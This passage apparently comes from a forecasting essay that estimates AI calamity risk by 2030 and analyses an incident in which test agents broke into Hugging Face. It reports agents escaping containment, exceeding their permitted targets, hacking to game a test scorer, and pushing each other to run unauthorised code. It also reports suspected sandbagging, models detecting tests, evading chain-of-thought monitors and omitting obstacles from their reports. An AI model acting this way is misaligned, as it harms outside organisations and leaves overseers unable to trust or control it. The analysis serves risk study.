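The earlier estimate of 10% for a $10 billion software loss, split evenly between attacks and faults, gives attacks about 5%. That estimate was based on AI being essential to a quarter of such events. With attack tools this cheap, half seems more plausible, which doubles the figure for attacks to about 10%. This is a judgment, and the published evidence is not enough to make it precise.

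AISI plans a version of Zero Energy with stronger network isolation and separate starting positions inside and outside the network. The estimate should rise a good deal if an open-weight model solves this version from outside while a human security team is defending the network. It should fall if, in nearly every run, the team catches the best models before they gain control.

### Biological misuse

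A biological attack requires someone who wants to cause mass death, a workable plan, the materials, skilled laboratory work and a release that starts an outbreak. The outbreak then has to spread faster than the public health response can contain it. AI can help most with planning and troubleshooting failed experiments, but it can't yet do much of the physical work. AI developers try to block the planning through refusals and monitoring, and companies that make DNA to order can block the supply of materials by checking orders and customers.

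Only one large randomised trial has tested how much a language model helps beginners in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025, on tasks that stand in for part of the laboratory work. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

Those percentages correspond to about four and five people, respectively. By a standard approximation, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a fifth to AI nearly tripling it. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but not by a statistically significant margin. So the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it is too imprecise to provide good evidence about smaller effects.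 It also did not include people with training who lack one particular skill, a group that worries some experts more, and the models it tested are now well over a year old.

Developers' own assessments of newer models are less reassuring. Anthropic and OpenAI each decide whether the models they sell have crossed the company's risk thresholds. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed CB-2. OpenAI rates the GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical", and says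 it is preparing for a model that reaches "Critical".

Outside testers do not agree about GPT-6.2 Astra either. thezvi reports that, compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model did slightly worse on OpenAI's tests for the "High" biological threshold and slightly better on those for "Critical". Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found a mixture, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. thezvi suspects that the model noticed the tests and underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). The variation in results is weak evidence of this, because different tests measure different skills. But if sandbagging is plausible, a low score is less reassuring than it was two years ago.

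In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was. Its *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the median expert's annual estimates. The last column converts them to the total risk through the end of 2030, assuming the yearly risk is constant.

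| Assumption | Each year | Over 4.1 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI as it was at the time of the survey | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| AI as good as a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| The same AI, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 1.6% |

On these figures, AI adds 4.8 percentage points without the safeguards and 0.4 with them. The experts mostly expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a test the researchers ran in 2025 suggested a model already had. That test used written questions, and Hong and colleagues' trial shows that written answers can be a poor guide to laboratory success. Like the Delphi study's mitigation figures, the figure with safeguards may partly reflect a general belief that precautions help. It also assumes that the screening is compulsory and works. Open-weight models undermine the other half of the package,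 as they do in cybersecurity.

For the model question, which requires only 1,000 deaths, 2% by the end of 2030 is a defensible placeholder. It lies between the increments with and without safeguards, closer to the lower one because of the trial. Repeating the trial with current models would be more useful than running another survey. If the new trial had several hundred participants and the models' safeguards were off, a clear advantage for the AI group would justify at least doubling the placeholder, and a result that ruled out even a modest advantage would justify halving it.

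### Loss of control over AI agents

People can lose control of an agent even if it has nothing like malice. An agent that has to pass a test may break into the computer that holds the answers, because that is one way to pass. For this to become a calamity, the agent must pursue something its operators did not intend, have the skills and access to do serious harm, get past the people and programs watching it, and do that harm before anyone stops it. Training is supposed to prevent the unwanted behaviour, monitoring to catch what training misses, and containment (restricted permissions and isolated computers) to limit the damage.

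OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 describes two versions of this danger inside an AI company. A research agent might acquire passwords or a copy of the model itself and run without authorisation. Or it might quietly corrupt research that later decisions depend on, for example by changing test results or misleading researchers about an experiment. Corrupted research would cause no immediate harm, so if this happened in 2029, it might lead to a disaster only after the deadline.

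The evidence on training is mixed, and most of it comes from developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test, built after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is weak evidence about how GPT-6 Astra acts in real work, because OpenAI designed and ran the test and used the result to announce a product, and because the model often detects that it is being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of over 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the same problem across the industry. It says models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous behaviour can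 go undetected before release.

Monitoring relies heavily on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. A person or a second program checks this text for signs of trouble. The method works only if the model has to write down its plan and does so accurately, and both conditions are becoming less likely to hold.

The first is measurable. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* looks at tasks that a model must answer without writing any reasoning, and puts Astra's time horizon on them between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The range is so wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. AISI's estimate, based on mathematics tasks alone, is 30 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the paper's researchers had expected the horizon to exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and to reach about 30 minutes at the end of the decade. If the new estimate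 is right, roughly four years of expected change happened in a few months. In thirty minutes, a person can plan how to hide something from a reviewer, but probably can't plan a long campaign against a well-defended company.

On honesty, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI gains nothing commercially by disclosing this, so the claim is more credible than the 0% above. thezvi expects chain-of-thought monitoring to have little value soon where it matters most, but accepts that monitors who see an agent's actions as well as its reasoning can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. For example, even if an agent hides its reasoning, copying a large file leaves a trace on the network, provided that someone has set up the logging and reads the logs.

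Containment has already failed several times, when agents under test entered real organisations' systems. These failures are strong evidence that the early steps on this path can happen. The later steps, in which an agent does damage on the scale of a calamity and people can't stop it, have no precedent.

The amount of work that companies hand to AI will matter as much as the models' behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. 80,000 Hours explains that by the time Anthropic reaches it, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything inside its AI development. In August Anthropic judged that its models had not reached that point. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that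 by November Ajeya Cotra of METR thought they had. If she is right, Anthropic needed the safeguards earlier than it expected.

A 3% chance of a $10 billion event by the end of 2030 is little more than a guess. It covers only events that an agent starts against its operators' wishes, so a cyberattack by an escaped agent counts here rather than in the earlier 10%. People who take the possibility of superintelligence before 2029 seriously will find 3% far too low, and those who trust Naam's figures for real work may find it high.

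Blind tests by outsiders could narrow the disagreement. The testers would plant agents with instructions to sabotage real projects at an AI company, without telling the monitoring staff when or where. If the staff missed a large share of the attempts, the estimated risk would rise above 3%, since a model acting on its own could presumably escape detection too. If they consistently caught the attempts, the estimate would fall, especially if they could do so when the agents wrote no reasoning.

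### Failure in infrastructure, finance and war

AI can cause a calamity without anyone attacking anything. An organisation gives an AI system control over something important, or lets people rely on its advice. The system makes a serious mistake, the people and automatic limits around it fail to catch the mistake, and the damage spreads to others before anyone can go back to the old way of working. LEAP's forecasters considered such errors among the most likely causes of harm, yet this path has received much less testing than the other three.

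The first risk AI adds is that people delegate more work to systems that often fail. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. These results come from some of the world's most expert users, working with their own product. The company also reports that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. At a water company, an engineer who relies on an agent's report to approve a change may therefore not learn that a safety check failed.

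AI also makes failures more likely to happen at the same time. Suppose 50 electricity companies each use different software, and each has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given month. The chance that ten or more fail together is negligible. If all 50 rely on one AI model and its developer releases a bad update, they may fail on the same day. The CrowdStrike outage followed this pattern with ordinary software. A fault in a model would be harder to find, because engineers can't read its weights the way they read code.

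Finance has the longest experience of fast automated mistakes. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, a US broker, sent millions of unintended orders and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, which nearly destroyed the firm but did not bring down others. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within the hour, and an automatic five-second pause on a futures exchange helped to halt the fall. Simple limits that operate independently of the trading program worked well there. But a market is easy to pause because trading can resume later, while a power grid or an intensive care ward can't be paused in the same way.

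In war the main safeguard is human approval of each target, which has worked less well. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado aircraft as an enemy missile. Its crew had very little time to check, and they fired, killing the two men on board. AI systems that propose targets faster than officers can examine them create the same time pressure. The deadly strike on an Iranian school in February may be an example, though the AI's role in it is still unclear. A mistaken strike would rarely kill 1,000 people. The larger danger is that a false warning or a misidentified attack starts or widens a war, but the model question excludes intended military harm, so most of the deaths in such a war would not count.

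This path accounts for the other half of the earlier 10%, or about a 5% chance of a $10 billion failure by the end of 2030. There is little evidence for raising or lowering that estimate. Organisations are handing more work to AI, which raises the risk, but the low success rates that Naam emphasises also discourage them from giving it control of anything critical. The risk may be highest when AI is reliable enough that people stop checking it but still wrong often enough to matter.

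Regulators could test this by having banks, hospitals and grid operators work for a day without their main AI supplier. If most kept essential services running, the 5% estimate would look too high. If an investigation traced simultaneous failures at several critical operators to one faulty model, that would be a reason to raise the estimate, even if the total cost stayed far below $10 billion.

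## Choosing indicators that would change the forecast

The estimates for the four paths came with tests whose results would raise or lower them, such as a repeat of the novice laboratory trial with current models. One person can follow perhaps ten such indicators over four years. An indicator is worth following if the forecaster is unsure of the result and learning it would noticeably change the forecast. Publicity is a poor guide to which indicators meet these conditions. For example, a new record on a famous benchmark can make headlines and leave the chance of a calamity almost unchanged.

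### What an answer is worth

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measure how informative an indicator is. They write *U* for the event that the forecaster ultimately cares about and *c* for the indicator, or "crux". The value of information (VOI) is

VOI = P(*c*) × KL(P(*U*|*c*) ‖ P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × KL(P(*U*|not *c*) ‖ P(*U*))

Here P(*U*) is the current forecast, P(*c*) is the chance that the indicator event happens, and P(not *c*) is the chance that it doesn't. P(*U*|*c*) and P(*U*|not *c*) are the forecasts that the same person would make after a yes and after a no. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability *q* has moved from an old probability *p*:

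KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = *q* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The size of a revision is zero if the forecast stays the same, and it grows as the probabilities before and after learning the answer move apart. An indicator's value of information (VOI) is the average size of the revision, weighted by how likely each answer is.

The most informative indicator imaginable would reveal whether *U* happens. Its VOI equals the entropy of *U*, a measure of how uncertain the forecaster is now:

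H(*U*) = −P(*U*) × ln P(*U*) − (1 − P(*U*)) × ln(1 − P(*U*))

Dividing the VOI by H(*U*) gives a percentage of the maximum, which allows comparisons between people with very different forecasts. H(*U*) is also the log-score penalty that forecasters expect if their probability is right, so the percentage is the share of that penalty they would expect the answer to remove.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a calamity a 10% chance, gives the indicator event a 30% chance, and would raise the forecast to 20% after a yes. The forecast after a no then follows from the other three numbers:

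P(*U*|not *c*) = (10% − 30% × 20%) / 70% = 5.7%

The divergence is 0.0444 for a yes and 0.0119 for a no, so the value of information (VOI) is 0.3 × 0.0444 + 0.7 × 0.0119 = 0.0216. The maximum possible VOI is the entropy, 0.325, so the indicator is worth about 6.7% of the maximum. A yes has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 and a no has one of 0.55. The percentage is low, even though a yes doubles the forecast, because the forecaster would still think there is an 80% chance of no calamity.

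The table compares this indicator with three others, also invented, for a forecaster who starts at 10%.

| Indicator | Chance of yes | Forecast after yes | Forecast after no | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A security test with an uncertain result | 30% | 20% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| An alarming but very unlikely event | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| An event that nearly everyone expects | 95% | 10.4% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
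| A benchmark record | 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.2% |

The alarming event would multiply the forecast by six, but it will probably never happen, so as an indicator it is worth about a third as much as the security test. It may still deserve a place on the list if watching for it takes no effort. Nearly all the value of tracking the expected event comes from the small chance that it does not happen.

The formula ignores timing. An indicator that resolves on 31 December 2030 is useless for a forecast with that deadline, whatever its score.

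### Questions from 24 interviews

To find out whether interviews with experts produce better indicators than the questions already on forecasting sites, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change this probability substantially, then later events that would change it again. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch represents an event happening or not happening, with a revised forecast at the end.

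The research team turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the team used their answers to choose a shorter list. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes forecasting each question on that list, and eleven experts answered random parts of it. On average, the superforecasters gave extinction a 0.25% chance and the experts gave it 16.8%. The table shows how informative they found some of the questions that resolve by 2030, as a percentage of the maximum.

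| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Biologists on a panel expect pathogens that could threaten extinction to become possible and cheap to make | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| After a costly incident, developers or experts conclude that a leading AI system behaved deceptively | 0.98% | 0.85% |
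| Governments bring AI into nuclear weapons control, or AI becomes a main worry of nuclear experts | 0.68% | not asked |
| AI systems buy goods and services on a large scale without human involvement | 0.02% | 0.98% |

For comparison, the superforecasters rated ten of the most popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). The best-known platform question, about a long-running bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test, scored 0.27%. Questions about AI-made films and chess-playing language models scored about zero.

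The ninefold advantage probably overstates the value of interviews. The team had already dropped most of the 75 questions, keeping mainly those that scored well in the quick round, but it chose the platform questions for their popularity. People who write questions for those sites also aren't trying to predict extinction. The result is stronger evidence against choosing indicators by popularity than for choosing them through expert interviews.

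The samples were also tiny, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. A question about AI systems that buy things on their own came second among the experts' 2030 questions, even though the team had picked it at random from the low scorers. A larger panel could easily rank the questions differently.

### How averages can contradict themselves

The forecaster's numbers have to fit together. The current forecast is the weighted average of the two conditional ones:

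P(*U*) = P(*c*) × P(*U*|*c*) + P(not *c*) × P(*U*|not *c*)

The last term can't be negative, so P(*U*|*c*) can't exceed P(*U*)/P(*c*). A forecaster who gives a calamity a 10% chance and the indicator a 30% chance can therefore put the calamity at no more than 33% if the indicator occurs. To go higher, they must raise the 10% or lower the 30%. Many forecasters struggled at first to give consistent numbers, so McCaslin and colleagues checked every answer this way and asked people to revise the ones that failed.

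Averages can fail the check even if every individual's estimates pass. For the top question in the table, on AI systems that shut people out, superforecasters on average gave a yes a 16% chance and thought it would make extinction 13.4 times as likely. Multiplying the two gives 2.1, so the cases where the answer is yes would contain more than twice the total risk.

One forecaster caused the contradiction by giving the event only a 0.5% chance but saying that, if it happened, they would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Multiplying the 0.5% chance by that hundredfold increase gives 0.5, which is allowed. The other seven gave the event an average chance of 18% and on average would hardly have changed their forecasts.

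McCaslin and colleagues avoid the impossible product by calculating each person's VOI before averaging. But the question's score still depends on the same forecaster, for whom it was worth 25% of the maximum. The other seven must have averaged about 0.5% for the group to reach 3.55%. If the question had scored 0.5%, the ninefold advantage over the platform questions would have been roughly sixfold. The researchers defend using the mean by arguing that an outlier in a small group may represent a real minority in a larger one. That is possible, but anyone who takes an indicator from a published ranking should look at the individual answers first.

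Averages are even less reliable when several indicators come out the same way. In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four events: the lockout, the dangerous pathogens, an AI accident that kills over a million people and is followed by an ineffective response, and the shutdown of an expensive AI system that had sought power. If all four happened, the group's estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times its current level. Multiplying the four average increases from the earlier survey would have given a factor of about 1,400. Part of that difference comes from the outlier and from changes in how the group's answers were averaged, but the events also overlap. If AI has killed a million people by accident, developers have probably already had to shut down a dangerous system, so learning about the shutdown as well would raise the estimate less than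 it would alone. If none of the four happened, the estimate would fall to about 0.3 times its current level.

### What would bring the two camps closer

An indicator can also help settle an argument. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on 22 participants who were either concerned or sceptical about AI risk. The concerned group's final forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds. The researchers then measured how much closer each answer would bring the two forecasts in every possible pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

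The best question was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. In one typical pair, the sceptic put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.20% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%.

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
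| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Forecast after yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast after no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would push these two people further apart, while a no would bring them closer because the concerned participant would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two probabilities of a yes into 22%, which makes the expected gap 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points, about one point smaller than before. On the researchers' measure, which is based on log scores, the answer would remove 5.35% of the disagreement.

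A much better crux is possible in principle. Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example in which Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both think it depends almost entirely on whether AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030. They disagree only because Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Finding out whether it happened would remove over 99% of their disagreement. The real participants found no similar crux, which suggests that they disagree mainly about what will happen after 2030 and how to interpret it. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute points out that if people with very different forecasts both thought one near-term question mattered that much, their forecasts would probably already be closer.

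The camps would also learn from different events. For the concerned group, the most informative 2030 question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would have lowered their own forecast from 25% to 6% if it happened. A theoretical solution to misalignment would have lowered it to 2%. Neither event would have changed the median sceptic's forecast of 0.1%. The sceptics would have learned most if superforecasters as a group raised their forecast of extinction to at least 5%. The second most informative event for them was top superforecasters predicting that technology able to cause human extinction would almost certainly exist by 2100.

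Indicators based on other people's opinions are convenient but indirect. If five respected researchers halve their estimates, they presumably have reasons, and a forecaster who learns those reasons should not count the researchers' change of mind as additional evidence. It would be better to ask the researchers now what would change their estimates, and use that as the indicator.

Some often-discussed topics had no value for the median member of either camp. They included annual US economic growth of at least 4% through 2030, a partisan split over AI, and a US law requiring tests before AI systems are deployed. The growth question had little value partly because several participants thought an ordinary boom could produce 4% growth. Growth of 15% would be less likely, but much harder to explain without powerful AI.

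Participants could have thought testing was useful even though the law had no value as an indicator. Legislators may pass such a law only after a scare, and that bad news can cancel out the law's direct benefit in a forecast. A legislator deciding whether to support the law needs an estimate of its direct effect, which value of information doesn't provide.

The direction of an update can be uncertain too. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant would have raised the risk of an existential catastrophe to 37% after two incidents in which AI killed increasing numbers of people. In hour-long forecasts on another version of the question, the median if the answer was yes was 17%, below the group's original 25%. Deaths show that AI is dangerous, but they may also frighten governments into action. A forecaster who hasn't decided beforehand which effect is stronger can use the same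 incident to justify raising or lowering the forecast.

Both studies concern existential catastrophe or extinction by 2100, so their scores do not directly apply to a $10 billion event by the end of 2030. Many of the sceptics thought killing everyone would be extremely difficult, an objection that hardly applies to an attack on payment systems. Evidence that agents can acquire money and avoid shutdown might therefore change their forecast of the smaller event much more than their forecast of extinction.

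### Cybercrime losses as an indicator

The cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI look like a promising indicator because the figures are official, appear every year and concern one of the main paths to a calamity. Besides the 2031 forecasts given earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute published the median LEAP expert's forecasts for 2026 and 2028. Reported losses grew about 27% a year, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the last column below shows what they would be if that rate continued.

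| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Past growth continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

If losses kept growing at their recent rate, they would pass the experts' rapid-progress forecast by 2031. A high total that year would therefore be weak evidence that AI had made crime grow faster, and it would arrive after the 2030 deadline. The 2026 total, which should be available in 2027, is early enough but will probably be hard to interpret. A total of $27 billion would be close to both the slow forecast and the old trend. Reaching $31 billion would require growth of almost 50% in a year.

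The 2028 total is the most useful of the three. As an illustration, assume a 25% chance of rapid progress, with the slow forecast covering all other cases. LEAP's median implies roughly a 50% chance that losses reach $50 billion in 2028 if progress is rapid. The chance under slow progress depends on how widely the forecasts spread around $35 billion. For 2031 under rapid progress, the experts' median was $70 billion, and they gave a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion. If the slow forecast for 2028 has the same proportional spread and follows a lognormal curve, losses would have about a 20% chance of reaching $50 billion that year.

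The likelihood ratio for a total of $50 billion or more is then 50% over 20%, or 2.5. Seeing such a total would raise the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 45%, and seeing a lower one would reduce it to 17%. The total is therefore fairly informative about the pace of AI.

The indicator is much less informative about whether a calamity will happen. Suppose the chance of a calamity is 16% with rapid AI progress and 8% with slow progress, which makes 10% overall. The forecast rises to 11.6% after a cybercrime total of at least $50 billion and falls to 9.4% after a lower total. The indicator is worth about 0.2% of the maximum, the same as the benchmark record in the first table. Its value is this low because rapid progress only doubles the risk in this example, and cybercrime totals are an imperfect guide to progress.

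The figure would be more useful if it measured something closer to the calamity. The experts expected deepfakes and automated, personalised deception to cause much of the increase, so the total could double through thousands of small frauds while power grids and hospitals became safer. The total can also rise because more victims file reports. A separate count of attacks that halted a hospital, bank or utility for more than a day would include fewer events but be better evidence about the path to a calamity.

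### A list to write down now

Each entry below has a threshold and a date before the end of 2030. The cybercrime and release questions come from LEAP, the deception and voting ones from McCaslin and colleagues, and the self-copying and shutdown ones from Rosenberg and colleagues, with some changes. The others come from the tests proposed for the four paths. All the dates are illustrative, as are the numerical thresholds for sabotage and simultaneous failures.

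| Indicator and threshold | Source of the answer | Date | Direction if yes | Direction if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model solves AISI's planned harder cyber range from outside while a human team defends it | AISI | End of 2028 | Well up | Slightly down |
| Reported cybercrime losses for 2028 reach $50 billion | FBI | End of 2029 | Slightly up | Slightly down |
| Novices using current AI without safeguards clearly outperform an internet-only group in the laboratory | New randomised trial | End of 2028 | Up | Down if the trial rules out even a modest advantage |
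| AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory | METR or a similar evaluator | End of 2028 | Well up | Down |
| Monitoring staff miss more than a quarter of planted sabotage attempts | Outside testers at an AI company | End of 2027 | Up | Down |
| Experts conclude that a leading AI system behaved deceptively in a costly incident | Published investigation | End of 2028 | Up | Little change |
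| A developer shuts down a system that cost at least $10 million because it sought power | Developer or regulator | End of 2028 | Up | Slightly down |
| One faulty model disrupts at least three critical operators at once | Official investigation | End of 2029 | Up | Slightly down |
| Most banks, hospitals and grid operators in an exercise keep essential services running for a day without their main AI supplier | Regulators | End of 2028 | Down | Up |
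| AI systems stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election | Court or election authority | End of 2029 | Up for institutional harm | Little change |
| The US, UK or EU restricts the first release of an AI system on safety grounds | Forecasting Research Institute | End of 2028 | Depends on the reason | Little change |

Before following any of these indicators, the forecaster should record the chance of a yes and the forecasts they would make after a yes and after a no, then check that those two forecasts, weighted by their chances, average to the current one. For example, using invented numbers, suppose a forecaster is at 10% and gives the self-copying test a 25% chance of a yes. If they would go to 22% after a yes, they have to go to 6% after a no. If 6% seems too low, at least one of the other numbers is wrong.

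Several entries depend on tests that nobody has promised to run. If no new laboratory trial has been run by the end of 2028, forecasters should treat the result as missing and not lower the forecast as though novices had failed. A cancelled test may be weak evidence, however. If an AI company agreed to a blind sabotage test and then withdrew without explanation, a forecaster could reasonably shift the forecast slightly in the direction a bad result would.

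## Weighing incidents and near misses

In 2026, AI agents broke into several real organisations without causing a calamity. An incident that stops short of calamity can mean that the danger is closer than people thought, or that the defences work. To decide which, a forecaster should find out what stopped it. If a safeguard did, and would probably do so again, the incident is partly good news. If the agents ran out of time, or doing more damage would not have served their goals, the next incident may be worse.

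### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

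Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and that some 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them.

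The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials for internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also broke into a customer's application on another cloud service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets, but no sign that anyone had tampered with public models and datasets.

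| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages through an internal OpenAI service and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw examples of both |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the internal service until it failed | Security staff found the intrusion and made repairs, and the tests resumed |
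| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and announced it on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI responded to an alert, stopped the tests, linked them to the break-in and announced its role |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in within about five days. The alert that exposed the second escape to OpenAI came 11 days after that escape and nearly eight weeks after the first. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it discovered that it was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

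It is less clear what stopped the attack. Hugging Face's response must have closed off some of the agents' access. But many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. OpenAI's monitoring played no part, since its alert came six days after the break-in ended. Hugging Face's defences deserve some credit, but a test schedule unrelated to safety may also have helped end the attack.

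The outside inquiry is much stronger evidence about the agents than about OpenAI's response to them. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It did not cover how well the safeguards worked, the full extent of the break-in or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they note any removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argues that serious AI incidents need an investigator with the access and editorial independence of the US board that investigates plane crashes. Without one, the public has to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of why its staff missed the earlier signs.

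Other incidents show that the problem extends beyond one company. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations. The Australian case mentioned earlier involved the portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that AISI and the security company Irregular also had incidents, which OpenAI later described as separate from the Hugging Face break-in.

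A forecaster needs to check that these cases have separate causes before counting them as additional evidence. The May, June and July episodes at OpenAI share a cause. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the behaviour emerged more than two months before the break-in. Together, the episodes therefore justify only one revision to the forecast for what they show about the agents. Each still counts separately as evidence about the staff, who had a new chance to stop the agents each time.

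### Counting the failures that remained

Nuclear engineers have a method for judging how close an incident came to disaster. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at about 9% of full power, and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The plant suffered no serious damage. In March 1979 the same valve failure and operator error occurred at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but that reactor was near full power. The operators took more than two hours to close off the leak, and about half of the reactor core melted.

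Later that year the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to find events like the one at Davis-Besse. Its analysts take the failures that occurred as given. They then use a model of the plant to estimate the chance that everything else standing between the incident and a damaged core would have failed as well:

P(disaster | incident) = P(failure 1) × P(failure 2 | 1) × P(failure 3 | 1 and 2) × …

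The programme calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

The same method applies to Hugging Face. Many organisations download its files, so one way agents could cause $10 billion of harm is by corrupting files that those organisations then run. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each is conditional on the failures above it having occurred.

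| Further failure | Chance |
|---|---|
| The agents pursue something destructive instead of a test score | 2% |
| They alter widely used files, and nobody notices in time | 20% |
| The altered files run at many important organisations | 25% |
| The losses reach $10 billion before those organisations recover | 5% |

The product is 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. By the nuclear programme's standards, that would make the July incident a precursor, but not a significant one. If each of the four guesses is three times too low, the product should be 81 times as high, or 0.4%, which is well above the threshold for a significant precursor. Nuclear analysts have records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has such records for AI agents, so the list of remaining failures is more useful than the product.

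The first line is the hardest to estimate. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents were trying to cause damage. But OpenAI found that agents did not always distrust goals they received from other agents. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. If one agent can recruit others like this, a single agent with a destructive goal might be enough, and 2% could be too low.

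The failures may also share a cause. An agent skilled enough at hacking to alter important files is probably also better than average at avoiding notice. OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of the message board in early July, and that one mistake weakened several later safeguards. Estimating each line separately and multiplying the results would therefore understate the chance of the failures happening together.

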